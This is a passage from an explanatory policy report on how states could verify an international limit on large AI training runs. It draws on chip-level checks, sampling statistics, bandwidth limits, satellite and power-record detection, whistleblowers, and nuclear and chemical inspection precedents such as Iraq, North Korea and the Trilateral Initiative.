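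Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. A chip could start only with approved software, record what it ran and sign the record with a secret key. Some of these features are already common because they protect customers' data. But they are not secure enough against a hostile government, and each side would also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. A Chinese official, for example, could reasonably wonder whether an American chip would sign false records on request. Older chips might also need replacing.

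*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or FlexHEG, is a design for adding the security from outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would sign statements about the chip's work. Tampering would erase the signing key and, optionally, disable the chip permanently. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure used for verification only has to ensure that tampering with many chips would be noticed. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Fitting it to 1.4 million of them would still be a large industrial project.

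### What 299 samples can show

A reviewer can check how declared chips are used by sampling, without examining every hour of every chip. Suppose a hidden run takes 1 per cent of the time on State A's declared chips, roughly what a run at the threshold would need in a quarter. The reviewer picks chips and times at random and establishes what each chip was doing at that moment. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks on a chip register, so 299 samples give a 95 per cent chance of hitting the run at least once, however many chips State A has declared. On average, three of the samples will land on the run.

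Sampling reduces how much the reviewer has to check, but the records from meters or fingerprints still have to cover all the chips all the time, because the operator must not know which moments the reviewer will choose.

The figure of 299 also depends on the reviewer classifying every sample correctly. The next table uses the published error rates as though they held across State A, and it ignores the state's declared training.

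| Classifier | Share of hidden training recognised | False-alarm rate | Samples for a 95% chance of a true hit | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 299 | 0 |
| Kimpson | 99.9% | 0.6% | 299 | 2 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, overall | 98.9% | 3.06% | 302 | 9 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, hardest disguise | 43% | 3.06% | 696 | 21 |

False alarms are a bigger problem than missed training, which a reviewer can offset by taking more samples. With the classifier in the third row, State A would produce about 12 flags if it were cheating and about nine if it were honest, but an honest country would reach 12 by chance roughly one time in five. A reviewer counting flags would need about 4,000 samples to tell the two cases apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. The reviewer would also have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because an honest country would produce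 about as many flags as the cheating one if 4 per cent of its ordinary work set off alarms instead of 3 per cent.

Investigating each flag is far better. Recomputing the work behind the 12 flagged samples takes little compute and should separate the three real hits from the nine mistakes. Meters and recomputation therefore work much better together than either does alone. The arithmetic holds only if each sample is an independent chance to catch the run. If the classifier misses a disguised run every time, more samples will not help, which is a reason to recompute some unflagged samples too.

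### Limiting the links between chips

As an alternative to observing the chips, an agreement could limit how fast they exchange data, which would make a large training run impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas customers' questions and the answers are mostly short texts. For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange at one byte per weight is a million megabytes. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to carry that, but it could carry more than a million words of text every second.

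Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of chips one of the most promising methods. In their example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow link to anything outside. At State A's assumed speed, one group of H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations on its own. The method needs small changes to existing equipment, access to the building, and monitoring to make sure nobody adds a cable. It requires no access to code and leaves text services almost unaffected, but services that send a lot of video would work less well. A hall with such limits also could not host a declared large training run.

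The protection works only if training continues to need heavy traffic, and researchers are working on methods that need much less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, the limits would slow a hidden run but not prevent it. They would also do little to restrict the attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning, which are usually text and so need little traffic.

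### Inspectors at the site

Inspectors cannot tell whether a rack is training a model by looking at it, but they can guard the taps and meters, witness the reference recordings and look for extra cables. They can also ask engineers to explain activity that doesn't fit a hall's declared use, such as a hall said to serve customers that is busiest at four in the morning. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

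Baker and colleagues describe three further sources that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. All three could start with little preparation and would not slow the chips down. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Automation may weaken these methods, since fewer employees could report a training run that AI agents largely manage.

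Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times at each of State A's 40 sites would take about 400 people, if five share each post. The inspectors would also learn a great deal about the companies they watched, and how to limit that is a separate question.

### Ready now, or in five years?

The 2025 Oxford report is the most optimistic about timing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. The agreements they rate as verifiable today are mainly to pool resources or, within political limits, to share chips or knowledge of risks. They judge that rules on what data centres compute, the kind State A has signed, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that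 both sides had verified.

Scher and Thiergart sound more pessimistic, writing that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. But they also think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments are willing to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the methods based on chips and external devices until research has advanced substantially. The three groups overlap, since Scher is also an author of the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's. They differ mainly over how much people on site can achieve until the hardware is available.

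The 2026 measurements support the optimists on one point, because power readings reveal more than Scher and Thiergart expected. But the measurements come from single chips and simulations, and no published result covers thousands of chips controlled by a determined state. If State A's agreement took effect next year, it would have to rely mainly on inspectors, with link limits in halls that only serve customers and recomputation where the operator could supply reliable records. Five years would be a long wait, because the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months.

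Two pilots should narrow the gap. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a system that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of H200s, but reports no results yet. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and have an independent team attack it. The company will not see the attackers' test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. This arrangement is worth copying because the people who build a detector are rarely the best at defeating it.

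IFP wants the US government to organise this work through an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The consortium would build prototypes, open test hardware to companies and non-profits, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The data centre would show what the methods cost when they all run at once, which can't be learned from experiments on a single chip. CAISI would need more money and steadier leadership, and IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year.

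An American demonstration might still fail to persuade Beijing. IFP also recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo Design cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Chinese engineers would have more reason to trust a verifiable data centre if they had chosen some of its equipment and tried to cheat its checks themselves.

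## How would reviewers find what a state has not declared?

State A has declared 40 sites. Chip counts, power meters and recomputation can reveal a good deal about those sites, but none of these checks would reveal an undeclared 41st site. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where the government ran a secret weapons programme beside the buildings they were visiting.

### Iraq before and after 1991

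Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. According to an account held by PNNL, an American national laboratory, guards escorted the inspectors to two or three facilities, and earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid the rest.

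The main problem in Iraq was the inspectors' limited legal powers. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that Iraq's agreement with the IAEA essentially limited access to certain points in declared facilities and gave the agency little information about anywhere else. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the inspected ones. It also produced and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities, as Australia's representative told the IAEA's Board of Governors in 1991.

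After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency access to any suspected nuclear site. The first team, in May 1991, found stripped and wrecked buildings. At a second site, Tarmiya, it noticed wiring for a huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim to have made transformers there. The team's photographs were studied by veterans of the American wartime bomb project who had worked with calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left.

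The discs were calutron magnets. When guards refused to let the next team into a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Reviewers of AI declarations could use the same mixture of clues, but could not expect the powers that the Security Council gave inspectors in a defeated country.

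### How samples contradicted North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how laboratories disproved the claim of a single operation. Inspectors had wiped the inside of the glove boxes where staff handled newly purified plutonium. Purification removes another element, americium-241, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. The americium equals roughly 5 per cent of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Laboratories can therefore use this ratio to date the separation, and the samples indicated three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

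The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste that had supposedly come from the same fuel. The proportions of plutonium isotopes differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel too. North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation might account for a few inconsistencies, but not the glove-box results.

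The analysis showed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but could not establish whether grams or kilograms were missing. The answer probably lay in two undeclared waste sites. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of both. North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise the sites, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997). Early images of one building showed two storeys, but in later ones earth covered the lower storey. Inspectors had walked through the building in September 1992 without finding a basement.

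North Korea refused the IAEA a proper inspection because the sites were military and because the agency had used a third party's information. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that military status did not exempt a site and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The samples were important because a government can dismiss a rival's satellite pictures as espionage more easily than it can dismiss dust from its own glove boxes. By the time the agency's board found North Korea in breach in April 1993, the country had announced that it would leave the treaty.

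### The Additional Protocol

These two cases led the IAEA's board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must declare much more than nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, the additions include uranium mines and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. States also report the specialised equipment they make or export.

Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and can ask for access elsewhere when a declaration contains inconsistencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location, but can give as little as two hours' notice for certain inspections at declared facilities. They can take environmental samples, such as dust from a wall, and search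 them for particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA then assesses the state as a whole, combining inspection results with information from public sources and other governments. It does not check every statement, and the protocol, as quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, forbids inspectors to verify the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

Even with these powers, the IAEA often cannot confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

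Two compromises in the protocol would be damaging in an AI agreement. First, Rosenthal and colleagues note that the lists of reportable equipment leave out dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. All AI chips would count as dual-use. Second, China and Russia accepted only the measures that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the strongest AI states would have to open their own territory.

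A smaller nuclear reform would transfer well to AI. Governments used to report a new nuclear plant only months before material arrived, but in 1992 the agency began asking for design information as soon as they decided to build. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* (last updated November 2026). If State A had to declare a data centre before breaking ground, an undeclared building site would itself be a breach, and reviewers could raise it before the first chip arrived.

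### The Soviet programme that defectors exposed

Samples and satellite images contributed less to exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975, but then greatly expanded its work on germ weapons, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that credible for years. Satellite images could show suspicious buildings, but a vaccine factory needs much the same equipment as a weapons plant.

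In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside. By then the programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. Insiders could also help reviewers of AI, because the purpose of a data centre, like that of a fermenter, depends on what people do with it.

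### What a hidden data centre gives away

Arms-control specialists call satellites, sensors and intelligence "national technical means" when a state uses them without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes them among ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. The table adds records and human sources. Its size limits for satellites and electricity come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

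| Source | What it can pick up | Innocent activity that looks the same | Smallest site it is likely to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling plant, power lines | Ordinary data centres, some factories | About 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Infrared images | A building whose temperature barely changes between day and night | Telephone exchanges, plants that run continuously | No established limit |
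| Electricity records | High demand that hardly varies | Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses | Reliable at 100,000; partly useful down to 1,000 |
| Customs, sales and bank records | Large purchases of chips | Resellers, stock in storage, cloud companies | Find buyers more readily than sites |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of the work | Legal secret projects, misunderstandings, grudges | Depends on how many people know |
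| Interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Bad memory, fear, legitimate secrecy | Depends on how many people know |
| Intelligence services | Orders, messages, plans | Legal military work, deliberate deception | Not public |

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws at least 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a large cooling plant beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Scher and Thiergart doubt that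 images will show whether a data centre houses AI chips, even when analysts recognise it as a data centre.

The limit of 10,000 is just about useful for State A's agreement. At the assumed speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, and 1,000 would need almost eight years. But the limit depends on power and heat, not the number of chips. If newer chips did twice the work per watt, a site drawing the same 10 megawatts would finish in under five months.

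The evidence for the limit is also thin. It comes largely from one open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a site at the top of that range could complete a forbidden run in about a month. Satellite analysts can therefore expect to find careless or hurried cheats, but they might miss a state that had planned its concealment for years.

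Public surveys make satellites look more capable than they are, because the surveys also use sources, such as press releases, that would not exist for a secret site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers discover sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then study permits and company documents. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of 20.2 million AI chips. Neither this share nor the 27 per cent of computing power in its August count is a detection rate, because Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites.

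Electricity records can show the same clue as at Tarmiya, a load too large for the declared use. Scher and colleagues say governments may share such data more readily than intelligence. But many innocent sites would also match. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, enough to power more than 50,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite worldwide estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but there are too many above 0.1 megawatts to visit them all.

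States might also build data centers where satellites are least useful. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed comparatively unlikely, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They find underground halls and disguised industrial buildings more plausible. Underwater sites would be easiest to notice during construction and maintenance. For underground sites, Scher and Thiergart point to sensing methods that governments already use to detect digging.

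### Following the chips and the money

Buying 30,000 H100s would cost more than $900 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. A government could hide the expense in a defence budget, but the seller would still have a record of the order. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips as fast as an H100 could reach State A's threshold in about three days if someone gathered them together. The true maximum is probably far lower because the unexplained chips have many owners, but some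 of them may be among the smuggled chips already described.

Sales records are most useful when the suspected state does not control the manufacturer. If State A made its own chips, its government could dictate the factory's records as well as the declaration. Reviewers would then need to compare those records with foreign suppliers' deliveries of memory and manufacturing equipment.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

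Satellite images can show a building and bank records can show a purchase, but someone who worked on a project can explain its purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes in which staff privately report a narrow set of violations, which would expose fewer trade secrets than leaks to the press.

If each of *n* people who know about a violation independently has a probability *p* of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is

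1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is half a per cent, the yearly chance is 63 per cent with 200 knowledgeable employees and about 10 per cent with 20. The Soviet case suggests that *p* can be far smaller under a repressive government. Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people and worked for about 15 years before Pasechnik left, so it produced one senior defector in some 450,000 person-years. At that rate, the yearly chance with 200 employees would be about 0.04 per cent. The comparison is crude because most Soviet staff knew only their own part of the work and lower-level sources had supplied fragments. It still suggests that reviewers should not treat silence from a closed state as evidence of compliance.

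Interviews work best once inspectors have a specific question. If engineers give different accounts of what a data hall was used for in March, they may be hiding something or may remember it differently. Documents can settle the question. In September 1991 inspectors seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad, and guards held the inspectors in the car park for three days. The documents included payrolls and organisation charts that showed the size of Iraq's weapons programme.

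### Small, rented and military sites

The main technical uncertainty is how well developers can train one model across scattered sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the sites and the fast links between them. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, which trained small models as well as ordinary methods did while exchanging data 500 times less often. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of State A's threshold.

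These results show that the method works, but not that a state could use it to train a frontier model without a large loss of speed. Reviewers should still plan for that possibility, because AI has changed a great deal since 2024.

Splitting a project across many sites makes each site less visible but gives reviewers more sites to find. If reviewers have a 10 per cent chance of finding each of twenty sites, and the chances are independent, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 1 per cent each, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The calculation fails if all twenty look like the same kind of innocent business, because analysts who misjudge one will probably misjudge them all.

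Satellite images would show nothing unusual if State A's developers rented chips in a declared data centre in another country. A run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Only the cloud company's customer records would connect the run to State A, and the customer might use a front company or split the order. An agreement should therefore require the host government to report large customers and State A to report what its developers run abroad. The secretariat could then compare the two reports. If the host has not joined the agreement, reviewers would have only bank records and intelligence.

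Reviewers may easily spot a large building on a military base without knowing what it is for. Armed forces have lawful reasons to run large computers, so heavy power use there proves little. In 1993, North Korea refused to let nuclear inspectors visit two sites, saying they were military. States should therefore agree beforehand that military status does not exempt a site.

Physical detection may not work at all against development that needs few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will become unmanageable sooner than controlling new chips or monitoring known ones. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, then after two years 1,000 H100s could produce a model as capable as today's threshold model in under eleven months. The building that housed them would look like a hotel from above. Fine-tuning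 a stolen model could take even fewer chips. Reviewers would then have to rely on information from people and the chip supply, and on noticing a new model's capabilities once somebody used it.

### What remains after the power goes off

The laboratories could date North Korea's plutonium years after its separation because radioactive decay leaves a record that nobody can alter. Particles also persist, and long after work had ended at undeclared locations in Iran, the IAEA (2023) was still reporting on nuclear material that had once been there.

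Computation leaves much less physical evidence behind. A chip that trained a forbidden model last year looks the same as one that served customers. Once an operator has erased the logs and memory, inspectors cannot find out when a training run took place by swabbing the rack. The finished model can be small enough to carry, since a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a single disk.

Useful traces survive mostly outside the building, in electricity bills, delivery notes, bank transfers, staff memories and old satellite pictures. The old photographs of the North Korean building revealed its hidden storey only because somebody had kept them. An AI secretariat should start archiving images and requiring utilities and suppliers to keep records before it suspects anyone, because it may not be able to recover that evidence later.

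### Why independent sources matter

Suppose four methods each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. If they all depend on the same clue, the chance stays at 30 per cent, even if reviewers add more methods that depend on that clue.

Independent sources of evidence also reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 buildings in State A use enough power to attract attention, and one of them hides a forbidden project. Satellite analysts flag that one and 5 per cent of the others, about 50 innocent buildings. Chip purchase records that clear nine in ten of these would cut the number to five. Electricity records might leave 40, because a cryptocurrency mine whose large cooling plant looks suspicious from above also uses a suspicious amount of electricity.

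The case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows that a claim can seem better supported than it is. The US Secretary of State told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile laboratories for germ weapons. The claim rested almost entirely on one of them, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A secretariat that receives similar warnings from three governments needs to know whether they all came from the same person, though intelligence services are reluctant to say.

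Baker and colleagues aim for six largely independent layers of verification, of which national intelligence is one, and treat satellite images and public information as supplements. They point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. More satellites would therefore do little to reveal a training run on rented foreign chips. Money would be better spent on developing the first reliable way to identify cloud customers than on another way to find large buildings.

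## How can inspectors learn enough without learning secrets?

Almost every check on State A would work better with more access, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm the declaration may also see what a rival could attack or copy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain it alone, because a state could end its rival's fear by opening its territory to inspectors, and states usually refuse to do this because the inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying.

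### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches for it. Let *p* be the chance that the watcher detects an unfinished attempt within a given period. It must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. But the access that makes detection possible must not give the watcher so large a military advantage that it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections can exist only if

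p_needed ≤ p_safe

where p_needed is the lowest detection rate that deters cheating and p_safe is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow.

The first number depends on what a cheat stands to gain. In simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

[s + p × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − c

Here *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within the period, *G* the gain from success, *c* the cost of trying and *V* the most that the other side can offer for compliance. A government that cheats loses *V* if it succeeds, because its new weapons soon become known, and also if the watcher notices before it succeeds. Suppose *s* is 0.2, *c* is 0.5 and *V* is 4. To deter cheating, the chance of noticing, *p*, must be at least 22 per cent if *G* is 10 and at least 84 per cent if *G* is 20. Governments will therefore need to monitor each other much more closely if they come to believe that a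 lead in AI would be decisive, even with the same chips and sensors.

A state can sometimes see enough to check compliance without the other side's permission. The naval treaties of the 1920s and early 1930s needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the dock. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. Its ministers feared that inspections would show France how weak British forces were, a weakness the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

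In the 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty became possible after they designed narrower checks. These included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing details of other missiles made there.

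Iraq after 1991 shows what happens when no such compromise is available. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, although he had suspended the programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Reviewers of AI could make the same mistake about a state that closes a data hall to them.

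The theory fits these cases well, but p_safe is partly a matter of opinion. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can also lead adversaries to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Four kinds of AI secret

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief who copies them has the finished product. But a reviewer never needs to read them. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the file, and only a machine that repeats the developer's work has to hold the weights. If that machine cannot leak them, assurance conflicts only mildly with secrecy.

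Training methods are harder to protect because a reviewer may have to examine a program to tell whether it is training a model. Even the total compute is revealing. If State A declares a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and a rival later tests the resulting model, the rival learns how much ability State A's developers get from each operation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is a military cost if it helps the rival in an arms race.

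Customer data belongs to people who are not parties to the agreement, so the obstacles to inspecting it are more legal than military. A random sample of State A's chip time would include hospital records, lawyers' drafts and perhaps a ministry's work. The reviewer needs to know only that the chips were being used to answer questions, so the content can stay inside a sealed machine.

The location of military computing poses the worst problem. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the conflict between verification and secrecy as impossible to change when the information that proves compliance is also what an attacker wants, as with a list of bases. A state gives away little by declaring a huge data centre, which satellites can already see, but more by declaring small military sites, which satellites miss.

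State A could partly solve this problem by submitting one fingerprint for each military site instead of its address. Rivals would learn how many sites there were but not where. If they later found a site on their own, State A would have to produce the entry that matched one of the fingerprints, or admit that it had never declared the site. However, nobody could inspect a site before finding it.

### Covering the equipment but answering the question

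The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the rules for managed access during a challenge inspection. The secretariat must name the site to the host at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The team watches the exits while it negotiates what it will see inside. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

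If the host withholds anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not cite national security to hide a violation, and inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections but never carried out a real one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) lists trial inspections in eight countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States. British officials concluded from their trials that, with careful preparation, they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host was too helpful. The trials used teams of only about ten people, and a large site might need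 many more.

No state had requested a real challenge inspection by 2021. Tucker points to political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The procedure for protecting secrets seems to have worked in rehearsals, so the reluctance came mainly from potential accusers.

In a data centre, the host could cover the racks and screens while inspectors counted cables and read a sealed power meter. Inspecting randomly chosen halls would help if a forbidden run took up a lot of space. Suppose a site has 20 halls and inspectors may enter five, chosen at random. If the run fills one hall, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If it fills five, they have an 81 per cent chance of entering at least one.

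Two of the rules for chemical weapons inspections would be far too lenient for AI. The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, or five days including the minimum notice, and an operator could erase its machines in one day. Inspectors also may not search people leaving the site, so someone could carry out a frontier model on a disk that fits in a pocket.

The duty to answer by other means would transfer better to AI. A developer that refused to show its code could instead run selected records through a sealed checking machine that both sides helped build. Baker and colleagues call for small "trusted clusters" of this kind, which each side could physically secure against the other.

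### A machine that answers only yes or no

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to solve a similar problem with plutonium from dismantled warheads. Both governments were considering placing surplus plutonium under inspection, but its shape and composition were secret, and converting it to an unclassified form could have taken decades. Shea (2001) recounts in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the partners examined every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

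An "information barrier" lets instruments measure a classified object but shows the inspector only whether it passed. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes three tests: the container must hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and the mass must exceed an agreed threshold. Shielded cabinets enclose the detectors and very simple computers, which have no hard drives. If anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power, which erases the data from memory.

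Inspectors can also run the system in an open mode, with unclassified plutonium and all the readings visible. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so it is harder for a cheat to program the equipment to work correctly only during tests.

American engineers built two prototypes, the second of which measured six attributes. Both developed intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was hidden, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. A checking machine for AI would have the same weakness. A "no" might mean that State A had cheated, that two chips had rounded a number differently or that a component had failed.

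The initiative ended for political reasons before any warhead plutonium was inspected. Technical work continued, and in 2009 specialists demonstrated a prototype of the full system. But passing the test would not have proved that an object came from a warhead, since any suitable lump of plutonium would also pass. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable unless inspectors open the weapon and compare it with a clear guide, which no owner will allow.

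For AI, the equivalent is a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether a sampled record matches the declared work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an even simpler version, where an auditor sends a challenge to a random chip. A late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the run's content.

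Yes-or-no answers protect a model's weights very well. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and a model with a trillion weights at one byte each contains 8 trillion bits. At a thousand answers a day, leaking all the weights would take about 22 million years.

Revealing a strategic fact takes far fewer bits. One yes-or-no answer can reveal whether a military site is busy. If inspectors could keep asking whether a run exceeded a threshold they chose, ten answers could narrow its size to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides must therefore fix the questions and thresholds in advance, as the Trilateral partners planned to do for plutonium.

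### Proof without disclosure

An information barrier collects the secret and then hides it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that this makes the equipment complex and hard for either side to trust. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they propose a test that avoids recording the secret at all. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

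In the protocol described by Glaser and Goldston (2015), the host presents a reference warhead and a second object that it says is identical. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the image that the reference warhead would produce. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object, and a neutron beam passes through both objects. If they match, each image exactly fills in its negative, and the inspector sees a uniform count that was predictable from the start. If the second object is a fake, a pattern appears in the counts.

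A dishonest host could load one set with the negative of the fake, but would then have to guess where the inspector would put that set. The host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds.

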